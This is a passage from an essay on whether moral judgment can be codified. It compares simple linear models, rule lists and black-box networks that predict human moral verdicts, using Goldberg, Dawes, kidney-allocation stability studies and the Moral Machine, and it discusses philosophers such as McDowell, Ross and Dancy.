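A shopkeeper who counts change upwards from the price to the banknote never subtracts, but subtraction always predicts the amount she hands over. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgement* (1960), Paul Hoffman called models like this "paramorphic". He was interested in how clinicians get from test results and symptoms to a diagnosis. A weighted sum of the results could often predict a clinician's decision, but Hoffman did not think the clinician was computing one.

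*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed that such a model can even do better than the person it imitates. Goldberg used personality-test profiles, each with 11 scores, from 861 psychiatric patients already diagnosed as psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that person's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical model's correlation was 0.31, and 25 of the 29 models did better than the psychologists whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the profiles and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, 72% still did better.

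His explanation was that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on two days, whereas a formula always gives it the same score. The psychologists' ratings contained a little useful information that no weighted sum of the scores could express, but the models gained more from being consistent than they lost by missing that information.

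Goldberg then averaged the 29 ratings of each patient, which cancelled out much of the inconsistency. The average rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a weighted sum fitted to it correlated 0.33. The difference was small and varied between hospitals, but it suggests that the psychologists knew something the weighted sum missed, and that their inconsistency had hidden it when Goldberg compared them one at a time.

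### Why so many weightings work

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reported a test of whether the models succeeded because they had found the weights each psychologist was using. He and a colleague replaced the weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each feature right, so that a better exam score always counted in a student's favour. They drew 10,000 sets of weights for each task and also tried equal weights. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the true outcomes.

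| What people predicted | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| The value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

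Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better. So a model of a judge can predict well without having the judge's weights.

Dawes explains this by a "flat maximum": near the best weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the output. Take two unrelated features, *X* and *Y*, with the same spread. One formula is *X* + 2*Y* and the other is 2*X* + *Y*, so they disagree completely about which feature matters more. Their correlation is still

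$$\frac{1\cdot 2+2\cdot 1}{\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{2^2+1^2}}=\frac{4}{5}$$

Suppose someone allocating kidneys counts waiting time twice as heavily as years of life gained, and a model counts them equally. If the differences between patients on the two features are unrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread, the person and the model choose the same patient in about 90% of pairs. When one patient is ahead on both features, any positive weights favor that patient.

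The form of the rule can be wrong too. In the ellipse experiment, the researchers gave each ellipse a value that depended on its size, shape and grayness:

$$\text{value} = ij + jk + ik$$

This rule consists entirely of interactions between features. An equally weighted sum of the features still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, because raising any feature raises the value and the interactions only affect by how much. The sum is inaccurate for ellipses with uneven feature values. An ellipse with feature values of 6, 1 and 1 is worth 13, and one with 4, 3 and 1 is worth 19, but both get the same score because their features add up to 8.

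Cousins and colleagues did a similar check for kidney allocation by simulating people who follow known rules. One simulated person gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, to each patient with dependents, and to each patient who has waited more than six years. The simulation then adds random error to the difference in points. Logistic regression, which has no thresholds, predicted 74% of this person's choices, while a model that could represent the thresholds predicted 76%. That gap of two percentage points separated a model with the wrong kind of rule from one with the right kind, though it would be easy to dismiss in data from real people.

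Pooling people's choices hides thresholds even more. Suppose four people each care only whether a patient has waited "long enough", and set the limit at two, four, six and eight years. As the wait grows, the share who think it is long enough rises by a quarter at each limit, roughly following a straight line. A linear model would fit the group well even though nobody in it weighs waiting time that way. The Moral Machine models were fitted to the pooled choices of millions of players, so we can't tell from them whether any one player adds up weights.

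### People who change their answers

People are inconsistent about moral questions, as Goldberg's psychologists were about a medical question with a known answer. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included.

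Three of the six pairs were easy. Over 99% of answers to these favoured the same patient, and people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided the participants, who gave their usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On all three divisive pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual answer, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. They also changed their answers more often when a model of their choices scored the two patients nearly equally. Boerstler and colleagues mention similar results for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants switched sides when asked again.

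*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in a larger study of 404 people, who each completed at least three sessions of 60 choices about who should get a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the features favoured different patients. The researchers trained a neural network on each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

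A person who thinks again and changes her mind hasn't made a mistake, but a statistical model that assumes fixed preferences has to count one of her two answers as an error. Keswani and colleagues found that the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been getting tired or have worked out what they cared about. Deciding which changes to ignore therefore requires a view about what good moral thinking is like.

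Instability is also easy to overestimate. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and checked how often one person's models agreed about new pairs. With logistic regression, the average was 83%. Models of different people agreed only somewhat less often, 78% of the time. But even for an imaginary person who applied a fixed list of priorities perfectly, the models agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 choices are too few to identify a rule exactly. Much of the apparent change between sessions therefore comes from having little data.

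These results make a tie between simple and complex models likely even if people's moral views are complicated. Suppose a person's considered view has exceptions to a simple rule in 5% of cases, and she gives the opposite of her considered answer 14% of the time. A perfect model of her view would correctly predict 86% of her answers, and the simple rule would predict 82.4%. Participants in the study by Cousins and colleagues made at most 600 choices each, 30% of which were used for testing. At most about nine of the test choices and 21 of the training choices would be exceptions. A black box might easily fail to learn the exceptions from so few examples, and it would then tie with the simple rule.

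### What the 1.2-point gap amounts to

The Moral Machine data are large enough to avoid the problem of small samples. In the results of Agrawal and colleagues, the neural network was 76.8% accurate, the hybrid model with 22 weights 75.6%, and the table of majority verdicts 80.4%, so 19.6% of the decisions went against the majority. If one treats those decisions as flipped labels, noise shrinks any difference in how often two models match the majority by the factor 1 − 2*n*, where *n* is 0.196. Dividing by that factor undoes the shrinkage:

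$$\frac{0.012}{1-2(0.196)} = \frac{0.012}{0.608} \approx 0.020$$

The 1.2-point gap in predicting individual decisions therefore corresponds to a gap of about 2 points in predicting majority verdicts. By the same formula, the network matches the majority in about 94% of cases and the hybrid in about 92%, weighting each dilemma by how often players saw it. The true ceiling for new dilemmas is somewhat below 80.4%, but even a ceiling of 78% would give a gap of only 2.1 points.

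A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes every dilemma has the same share of dissenters. Semenova and colleagues consider noise that varies from case to case more realistic, and the kidney results support them, since people hardly ever changed their answers to easy pairs. What matters is how divided players were in the particular dilemmas where the network was right and the hybrid was wrong:

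| Majority in the dilemmas that separate the models | Majority verdicts behind the 1.2-point gap |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3 points |
| 80.4% (the average) | 2.0 points |
| 70% | 3.0 points |
| 55% | 12 points |

Agrawal and colleagues list the five dilemmas on which the network and the hybrid differed most. The majorities in these dilemmas ranged from 63% to about 80% and averaged 70%. If these majorities are typical, the gap is closer to 3 points than 2, but five extreme cases are weak evidence.

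Failing to match a 55% majority also may not be an error. If the other 45% hold a different view and would repeat it if asked again, the community has no shared verdict for a code to capture. If everyone would agree on reflection but people often answer carelessly, there is a shared verdict and the model has missed it. A single answer from each stranger can't distinguish these cases, because both can produce the same 55%.

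### Rare cases and new kinds of case

Average accuracy weights cases by how often they occur, whereas philosophers look for a case that refutes a principle. The principle that people should save as many lives as possible seems to imply that a surgeon may kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Almost everybody rejects this, and one clear example is enough to show that the principle needs changing. But no surgeon's records contain such a case, so adding an exception for it wouldn't raise the accuracy of a model tested on those records.

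Suppose a code says to keep one's promises but lacks an exception for promises obtained by fraud. If such promises make up one in 500, the omission lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A sample of 5,000 promises would include about ten of them, so a black box trained on it might not learn the exception either. The two would then be equally accurate because both were wrong about fraud. Defenders of the uncodifiability thesis, who think there will always be more exceptions to find, would also expect equal average accuracy.

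Held-out tests are also limited because the test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases. Suppose that in one hospital the patients who have waited longest are nearly always the sickest, with a correlation of 0.9 between waiting time and sickness. One formula weights waiting time twice as heavily as sickness, and the other does the reverse. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, they choose the same patient in about 95% of pairs, so a test in that hospital could hardly distinguish them. In a hospital where waiting time and sickness are unrelated, they would agree in only about 80% of pairs.

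A moral code also has to work in unfamiliar kinds of cases. Two models that are equally accurate on cases about pedestrians might give quite different answers about who should get a kidney or whether to keep a promise, if they could be applied to those questions. The Moral Machine models have weights for doctors, dogs and red lights, so someone would have to decide what corresponds to a red light before applying them to a broken promise.

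### What a gap does not show

When a black box beats a simple model, the reason may be that the simple model's features were badly prepared. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time on average, and weighted sums fitted to their judgments were right 72% of the time. Most officers (77%) did better than their own models, so they seemed to have a skill that a weighted sum couldn't capture. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very uneven distributions, with a few extreme values. After he rescaled the ratios and refitted the weighted sums, 72% of the models did better than the officers.

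Nothing about the officers had changed, so the original gap was no evidence that formulas couldn't capture their skill. Similarly, one rule the hybrid lacked was to save humans before animals, so the network's lead over it didn't show that Moral Machine players' judgments were too subtle for rules.

An accuracy gap can also come from a poor search for rules. In the Moral Machine study, an automatic method that started with over a thousand terms was less accurate than a hand-built model with 28 terms. If the researchers had tried only the automatic method, they would have underestimated how well short rules could do. A failed search is stronger evidence against short rules when several teams have tried hard with different features, but even then it shows only that such rules are hard to find.

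The black box may also be more accurate because it predicts patterns in people's judgments that nobody would want in a moral code. If tired people tend to favour the patient shown on the left, a network given the layout and the time of day can use both to predict their choices. A readable code that ignored both would predict those choices less accurately but would be a better moral code.

### Predicting verdicts and being right

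Goldberg could check the psychologists' judgments against the patients' diagnoses, so he could show that the models both resembled the psychologists and were right more often. Researchers who study who should get a kidney have no separate record of the right answers to check people's choices against.

If a person has sound values but applies them unevenly, a model that removes the unevenness may express her values better than her own choices do. This applies Goldberg's result to ethics, and it's reasonable to hope that it holds for random slips, but removing them doesn't correct mistakes that people share. The average of the 29 psychologists' judgments had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a formula that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others had a correlation of 0.44. Averaging had removed much of the random error, but the psychologists still weighted the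 scores wrongly.

In ethics, nobody can calculate the equivalent of 0.44. When Moral Machine players chose between saving a person and saving a dog, they were less willing to save the person if that person was a criminal. A model that matches the players perfectly will include that preference, and it will be equally accurate whether the preference is a moral insight or a prejudice. More players would make the estimate of the preference more precise but wouldn't show which it is.

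These experiments also don't directly test the uncodifiability thesis, since millions of people playing an online game are not a sample of people with good moral judgment. If their choices follow a short formula, a defender of the thesis can reply that wise people would notice more. That reply is fair, but to make it testable, the defender has to say who the wise people are without choosing them for disagreeing with the formula.

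### Experiments that would tell more

The simplest improvement is to label each case with the majority answer from many people. Suppose each person gives the common verdict 80% of the time. With 25 people per case, the label will be wrong less than once in a thousand cases. A simple rule that is wrong in about 5% of cases would then trail a perfect model by almost the full five points, compared with three when each label is one person's answer. In cases where people give the common verdict only 60% of the time, the majority of 25 would still be wrong about 15% of the time, and the measured gap would be about 3.5 points instead of one. This method requires 25 times as many answers per case. It also hides disagreement between people, so researchers studying one person's views should ask that person the same question many times instead.

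Researchers could also test the models on cases chosen because the models disagree. If a rule list and a black box give different verdicts in 2% of cases, a random test of 1,000 cases contains only about 20 that can separate them. Researchers could instead generate many thousands of cases, keep 1,000 on which the models disagree, and ask new people about those. They should select cases by disagreement, because selecting one model's known mistakes would guarantee that the other looked better. The most informative cases are those where nearly everyone then gives the same answer, since noise in the answers can't explain a model's error there. If the black box got most of these right, and people couldn't say what the cases had in common even after seeing them, that would be evidence against short rules.

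The hardest test would be to fit a code and a black box to judgments about, say, who should get a kidney, and then, without changing either, use them to predict judgments in a new domain, such as who should get a ventilator or a place in a drug trial. Researchers would have to decide in advance how each feature carries over, because otherwise they could adjust the code until it fitted. A code that had only matched patterns in the kidney data should do much worse in the new domain. If the code stayed accurate there and the black box didn't, the code would probably have captured something that people treat as a reason in both domains.

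## Is moral judgment more like recognising an object or like weighing listed factors?

Moral judgment seems to involve both recognition and weighing listed factors. Noticing that a joke has humiliated someone is more like recognising a chair, which people do at a glance although hardly anyone could write instructions for it. Choosing between two patients from a form that lists their needs is more like choosing between two flats by comparing the rent, the size and the distance to work. Interpretable models usually do well at weighing listed factors, but they do badly at recognising objects when they start from raw pixels. Philosophers have defended versions of both views of moral judgment, and neither fits all the evidence.

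### Seeing what a situation requires

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gave the best-known account of moral judgment as a kind of recognition. He thought that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which he called "a sort of perceptual capacity". Suppose a woman is about to leave for a party that will be fun and where the host is expecting her. She then learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. In McDowell's account, she sees her friend's trouble as the fact that matters and stays to talk, without giving each fact a weight and comparing the totals.

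The other facts drop out altogether, which McDowell calls "silencing". When courage requires someone to face a danger, a courageous person sees the danger as no reason at all to run away, not even an outweighed one. Someone who feels tempted to run and stays anyway has self-control, which McDowell, following Aristotle, distinguishes from virtue.

Silencing also happens in every rule list. Once a 19-year-old man fits the first rule in the Broward County list, his clean record makes no difference. McDowell also allows that whether courage requires facing a danger depends partly on how large the danger is compared with what is at stake, but he treats this comparison as part of the act of seeing.

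McDowell rejected moral codes for a different reason. He thought any code, however subtle, would sooner or later give an answer that seemed wrong. People resist this because they assume that anyone who judges consistently must be following a formula. He answered them with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and continues the series correctly up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and nobody can persuade him that he has made a mistake. All his earlier answers fitted both our understanding of the instruction and his. McDowell thought the rest of us agree because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and that moral judgment can be consistent in the same way without a formula.

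This argument removes one reason to expect a moral code to exist, but it isn't evidence that there is none, because it applies just as well to adding 2, which plainly has a rule. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) that it would apply wherever people use concepts, so it identifies nothing special about morality. McDowell's claim that exceptions will always turn up therefore needs separate support. He mostly appeals to how implausible a complete code should seem "to an unprejudiced eye".

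Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, brothers who taught philosophy and engineering at Berkeley, came to a similar view by thinking about skills. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor told her, while an experienced driver responds to the engine and the road, often without being able to state a rule. They thought that expertise in general develops from following rules to responding directly to the situation, and they extended this to ethics.

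An expert who can't state a rule may still be judging in a way that a rule describes. McKeever and Ridge note that a person can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar consists of rules. Moral skill also lacks some of the feedback that trains a driver. A driver who changes gear at the wrong time can hear the engine labour, but someone with a moral blind spot may never find out, and practice may only make his prejudiced judgments come more easily.

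### Ross's seven duties

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, gave a list of factors short enough to memorise. We have duties to keep promises (including the implied promise not to lie), to make up for wrongs we have done, to return services, to see that people get the happiness they merit, to do good, to improve ourselves, and not to injure others. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each counts for or against an act but another can outweigh it. If someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, the duty to help outweighs the duty to keep the promise.

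Ross didn't think his list of duties could be reduced to producing as much good as possible. He wrote that if keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, he wouldn't hesitate to keep the promise. He also considered the duty not to injure people more binding than the duty to benefit them, so he thought it generally wrong to kill one person to keep another alive.

But he gave no formula for combining the duties. He held that we know the general duties as surely as the axioms of geometry, while a verdict on a particular act is only a probable opinion. Even if we knew all of an act's effects, "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that it is right on the whole. He compared this to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. Nobody deduces its overall beauty from a list of its merits and defects.

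If Ross's list were a scoring system, it would include the features and whether each counts for or against an act, but hardly any weights. It might still predict many of the judgments people make, since Dawes found that weights often matter little when every feature has the right direction. But it wouldn't settle close cases, where people most need help.

McDowell thinks a virtuous person no longer sees the considerations against the right choice as reasons. Ross thinks someone who rightly breaks a promise still recognises the duty to keep it. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews about who should get a kidney, one participant chose a patient with a dependent over one who would live longer, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Ross's account fits this response better. McDowell could reply that he was describing virtuous people rather than typical ones, but it is hard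 to see why a virtuous person should sleep soundly after that choice.

### When a reason changes sides

Ross assumed that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. Jonathan Dancy denies this. He is the leading defender of particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on principles. His main argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* is holism about reasons. A feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. If an object looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but it is a reason to believe the object is blue if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red. In ethics, it is usually good to wipe the sweat from someone's brow, but a torturer's sweat is no reason to wipe his.

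A joke makes it easy to put this in numbers. Let *f* be 1 if a remark is funny and 0 if not, and let *m* be 1 if it mocks someone in the room. Suppose the value of making the remark is

$$\text{value} = 2f - 3m - 4fm$$

Suppose a dull, harmless remark scores 0, a funny, harmless one 2, a dull insult −3, and a funny insult −5 because everybody laughs at the victim. Being funny then adds 2 to a harmless remark but takes 2 away from an insult. A purely additive model, such as a plain GAM, can't represent this because "funny" has to contribute the same amount in both cases, but an EBM can if it includes a term for the two features together.

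Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, proves that some patterns of verdicts are beyond any additive model. He gives each factor *x* the value 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and multiplies it by a weight *w*. One ought to act if the sum is zero or more. In his example, a bomb goes off if two switches, in London and Chicago, are in different positions. Two villains each plan to flip one at midnight, neither knowing about the other, so we ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. The sum must therefore be negative when both get past and when neither does:

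$$w_1+w_2<0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -w_1-w_2<0$$

Adding these gives 0 < 0, so no weights work. The switches behave like those of the staircase lamp, so the remedy is again a single interaction term, −*x*₁*x*₂, which is positive exactly when one villain gets through and the other doesn't.

Defenders of additivity reply that the real reason to panic is the single feature that the bomb will go off, not the villains. Roger Crisp's *Ethics without reasons?* (2007) similarly argues that the reasons in Dancy's cases derive from deeper ones, some of which never change direction. For example, the fact that an act makes an animal suffer always counts against it. Wolfgang Schwarz goes further and treats additivity as a constraint on how we should describe our values. Happiness seems good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, but we can still add up the values if we include a separate feature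 for whether people get what they deserve.

One can probably save additivity this way in any example, but only by moving the interaction from the formula into the feature. Somebody now has to recognise what people deserve, which may be as hard as answering the original question. The Moral Machine researchers did something similar when they added a contrast between humans and animals, but anyone can tell a human from a dog without first deciding whom to save.

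Keeling's second objection doesn't depend on strange cases. Sometimes either of two factors is enough to justify an act, and sometimes both are necessary. His additive model can represent only the first kind of case if a sum of exactly zero counts as enough, and only the second if the sum has to be above zero. A scoring system avoids this problem with a starting value that can differ between kinds of decision. It is unclear what such a value would stand for in a theory of reasons, and Keeling argues that no plausible change to the model avoids the dilemma.

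### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often assume, without saying so, that moral factors are additive, meaning that each contributes a fixed amount to the overall judgment. In 1975, James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with one who, hoping for the same money, sees his cousin accidentally drowning and does nothing. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Kagan (1988) objected in *The additive fallacy* that, unless additivity holds, a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large difference in another.

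Suppose an act is as bad as the worse of its motive and its deed. Greed scores 10, killing 8 and letting die 3. Both of Rachels's men then score 10, so the deed seems not to matter. If neither man had a bad motive, they would score 8 and 3. Experimenters who vary one feature in a single scenario and report its "effect" risk the same mistake. Varying many features at once, as the Moral Machine did, lets researchers check whether an effect stays the same in different cases.

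### Does holism rule out rules?

If Dancy's cases are genuine and we keep his description of them, holism shows that purely additive rules fail, but not that all rules do. The formula for jokes is holist, since being funny counts in favour in some cases and against in others, yet a person could apply it as a rule. McKeever and Ridge make the general point that how a reason counts may depend on context and still follow a pattern that someone could write down. In their reading of Kant, for example, making someone happy counts in an act's favour when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

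Any verdicts that depend only on a finite list of yes-or-no features can be captured by a rule. Ten features allow 1,024 combinations, and a model with a term for every set of features can reproduce any verdicts on those combinations. With twenty features, the model would need over a million terms, too many for anyone to read. Holism about a fixed list can therefore make a code too long to use, but not impossible.

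Suppose a generalist, Dancy's term for a defender of principles, says that promising to do something is a reason to do it, unless the act is immoral. Somebody objects that a promise made under threat doesn't count either, so the generalist adds that condition, and then another. One of Dancy's answers, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the lengthening principle no longer states a reason. It only guarantees that there is one somewhere inside it. The absence of a threat is what he calls an enabling condition, which allows the promise to be a reason but isn't a reason itself.

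That point is a good one about explanation, but it matters less to someone writing a code of ethics. A person who applies the long principle reaches the same verdict whether she calls the absence of a threat a reason or an enabling condition. In a statistical model, both would appear as interactions.

Dancy's second answer is that if holism is true, any principle that held without exception would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just were being a pleasure that involves no malice, that principle would be no accident, even though pleasure would count in some cases and not in others. Dancy's worry still has some force for codes, because a code has to work in new cases, and a pattern that has held by accident might not continue.

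The most serious threat to codification is Dancy's remark that adding conditions to a principle has no obvious stopping point. If the conditions never run out, no finite code is complete. But Dancy also allows that we might become unable to think of further counterexamples, leaving a very complex principle with no known counterexample. Holism doesn't settle which would happen. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, describes particularists as denying that anyone could state in finite terms either when a feature gives a reason or how reasons combine. He argues that if both denials are true, it is no longer clear what "counting in favour" means. Ross avoids this problem because he denies only that we could state how reasons combine, and each of his factors always counts in the same direction.

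McKeever and Ridge also argue that a wise person can judge reliably in all sorts of new circumstances. They think this is possible only if a finite number of considerations matter and a finite number of conditions affect them in regular ways. Critics reply that even the wisest people may cope with most new cases but fail in utterly unfamiliar ones. This reply weakens the argument for a complete code, but it also makes McDowell's virtuous person a less reliable standard for showing that a code has gone wrong.

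### How moral judgment compares with photographs and tables

The comparison between machine-learning methods suggests four questions about moral judgment. The table gives the answers for a typical image task and a typical tabular dataset of past cases.

| Question | Finding a chair in a photograph | Predicting re-arrest from a record |
|---|---|---|
| Do the relevant features come already named? | No | Yes |
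| Are interactions between the inputs few? | No | Usually |
| Are the labels noisy? | Hardly | Very |
| Can people state their grounds? | Only in part | Yes, as a list of factors |

Moral judgment in ordinary life is like recognising an object in a photograph in that we have to identify the relevant factors ourselves. For example, "I'll probably see you on Friday" may or may not be a promise. Ross says that one has to study the situation as fully as one can before deciding which duty is more pressing. Simple rules did well in experiments that removed the step of identifying the factors, but fixed weights for words did badly when researchers left it in.

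Once the features have names, there seem to be few interactions among them, at least within one kind of decision, and people's own accounts may exaggerate those. One of Keswani's interviewees said they gave waiting time more weight in one pair of patients than in another because the patients in that pair were more alike in other respects. A sum with fixed weights would behave in much the same way, since waiting time decides more cases when little else differs. But the researchers' patient profiles left out most of the circumstances that could have made a feature count the other way, such as a patient having got onto the list by fraud. The results therefore show few interactions among the features of routine cases, but there could be many more in unusual ones.

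Moral labels are noisy in hard cases but almost free of noise in easy ones. Nearly everyone consistently gives the same answer about some pairs of kidney patients, just as they would if asked whether something is a chair. The two philosophical pictures explain the noise in hard cases differently. McDowell thinks that moral reality is very hard to see clearly and that selfish fantasy distorts our view of it. Much of the disagreement would then be error, and a better judge could find the right answer. He also accepts that there isn't always one right answer, and in those cases capturing more of the situation would not make a model more accurate.

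People can say more about how they made a moral choice than about how they recognise a chair. Keswani and colleagues gave their interviewees five descriptions of how someone might decide: following one's gut, avoiding regret, seeking satisfaction, applying if-then rules, and adding up weighted features. Most people said that the last two fitted them best. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that moral judgment is all intuition, because the researchers had asked people to imagine helping a hospital write its rules, and many mixed up how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

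People can also name a reason for a moral judgment without being able to show that it settles the matter. The woman who misses the party can say that her friend was in trouble. If someone asks why that mattered more than her host's feelings, she may be unable to add much beyond "Don't you see?", the sort of appeal McDowell expects in hard cases. Similarly, a birdwatcher can point to a beak without being able to say exactly what about its shape identified the species.

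### Noticing first, weighing second

These answers suggest that noticing what matters is like recognising an object, while combining what one has noticed is like weighing listed factors. A concept bottleneck model has the same two steps, since a network scores concepts and a readable step then adds up the scores. Ross's account is similar, except that he thought nobody could write down the second step.

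McDowell also describes two stages but divides them differently. In the first, a person sees all the facts of the case in light of their whole idea of how to live, and one fact stands out. In the second, that fact combines with an ordinary concern, such as concern for one's friends, and leads to action, with nothing left to weigh. If he is right, a readable second stage is easy to write but of little use, because the first stage has already resolved the conflict.

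His argument that the first step can't be broken up starts from kindness. Sometimes sparing one person's feelings is wrong because someone else has a right that matters more. If kindness is a virtue that leads only to right acts, a fully kind person must be able to notice rights as well as feelings, and to tell which should decide the case. The same is true of every other virtue. A reliable detector of kindness would therefore have to detect everything else that matters morally.

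"Cruel" raises the same problem. A dentist who drills without an anaesthetic causes great pain, which is cruel if the dentist only wants to save money, but not if the patient is allergic to the anaesthetic and the tooth is badly infected. Applying the word requires deciding whether the pain was justified, which is most of the moral judgment. "Never be cruel" looks like a short rule that is never wrong only because the person applying it has already made that judgment. The bird models had the same fault when their score for a curved beak depended on having recognised the species.

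Particularists can't use both this objection and Dancy's examples for the same word. Dancy thinks that a cruel response is sometimes what a situation calls for, and that wiping the torturer's brow is considerate but no better for it. Both claims make sense only if we can recognise cruelty and consideration before we know whether the act is right. That makes recognition and judgment separate steps, though the judgment has to account for interactions between features. If "cruel" instead includes the verdict, cruelty always counts against an act, which rules out Dancy's example.

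The mixed view can avoid words like "cruel" by using plainer features: whether the act causes pain, what its purpose is, who consented, and whether there was another way. People who disagree about the dentist could agree on these. Researchers could test a feature by comparing how often people who condemn an act and people who defend it mark the feature as present. If the rates are equal, the feature probably doesn't contain the verdict. Ross's duties would give mixed results, since people can often agree that someone made a promise while disagreeing about how much happiness he deserves.

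Evidence on how well plain features predict moral verdicts is limited. Morlat and colleagues assigned circumstances to their stories by hand, and these were enough to predict most verdicts on euthanasia and illegal protest, but not on selfish lies. Separating the two steps apparently works for some kinds of act but not yet for others.

It also works only for features that somebody has already listed. A transplant committee could train its staff to record waiting time and dependents in the same way whichever patient they favour. But suppose one patient paid another for her place in the queue. The form has no box for that, and its scores will be wrong until someone sees that the payment matters and adds one.

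## What would each answer mean for writing ethics down as rules?

A short code of moral rules might match a black box's accuracy from the start, match it only after someone has named the relevant factors, or remain less accurate. How much a gap in accuracy matters depends on what the code is for.

### If a short code matches the black box

Suppose a transplant committee finds six rules that predict its verdicts as well as the best network does. New members could learn the rules quickly and use them for patients like those in the records. But the rules might not explain why those verdicts are right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McKeever and Ridge distinguish "standards", which explain what makes acts right, from "guides", which help people act well. On the stock market, "buy low and sell high" is a standard, because it explains success even though it doesn't help anyone choose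 shares. "Have a diversified portfolio" is a guide, since it is good advice but doesn't explain what success is. A code that only predicts verdicts may be no more than a guide. A particularist could consistently use it while denying that any principle explains rightness, though McKeever and Ridge know of nobody who has taken that position.

The code would also include the committee's prejudices, just as the Moral Machine model includes players' lower regard for criminals' lives. Rudin argues that people can detect and debate bias much more easily in an interpretable model. The committee could find the rule about past crimes and delete it. The code would then predict the old verdicts less accurately, but the committee should want that if it thinks those verdicts were unfair. But deleting one rule may not be enough. If the code still favours patients with steady jobs, it will continue to disadvantage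 former prisoners, who have more trouble finding work.

A code that works for the recorded cases may fail elsewhere. The philosopher Richard Holton suggests a way to write rules that allows for this. He reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one. Holton thinks that some principle explains each moral truth, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. A committee could add his clause to every rule, but someone would have to judge in each case whether another principle overrides it.

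### If the match depends on someone naming the factors

The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of the rule "teachers must assign work appropriate to their students' abilities". It is short and hard to dispute, but a teacher still has to judge what each student can do. McKeever and Ridge ask whether an exhausted runner may cool off under a tree on someone else's land. The rule "respect property rights" doesn't settle this, even for someone who knows all the non-moral facts.

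Such rules are still useful because they narrow the question. A court that has to make punishments proportional to crimes knows that it must rank crimes by seriousness, though it doesn't yet know the ranking.

People can apply this kind of code consistently only if they recognise the same factors in each case. Suppose a rule for excusing broken promises has three conditions, and two people reading the same stories agree on whether each condition is met 90% of the time. If their disagreements are independent, they agree on all three only 73% of the time. Replacing a vague condition with a plainer one may therefore improve the code more than finding better weights.

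### If a gap remains

Suppose several teams search for years, with different features, and a black box still predicts moral verdicts much better than any short code. This would not show that ethics can't be codified, because a trained network is itself a code in a thin sense. It is an explicit, finite list of numbers with a fixed procedure for combining them, and a person could in principle apply it to a new case by hand. But that would take far too long to help someone who has to decide something. Delphi has 11 billion parameters, so using each of them just once, at one per second, would take about 350 years.

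Most philosophers accept that moral facts supervene on natural ones, which means that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In principle, then, ethics could be codified as a list that pairs every complete description of an act and its circumstances with the right verdict. McKeever and Ridge report that both sides of the debate over moral principles generally agree that such a list doesn't contain any. It would be unmanageably long and full of irrelevant details, and it wouldn't explain anything. A network is far shorter, and people can build one, but it also mixes relevant and irrelevant details and doesn't explain its verdicts.

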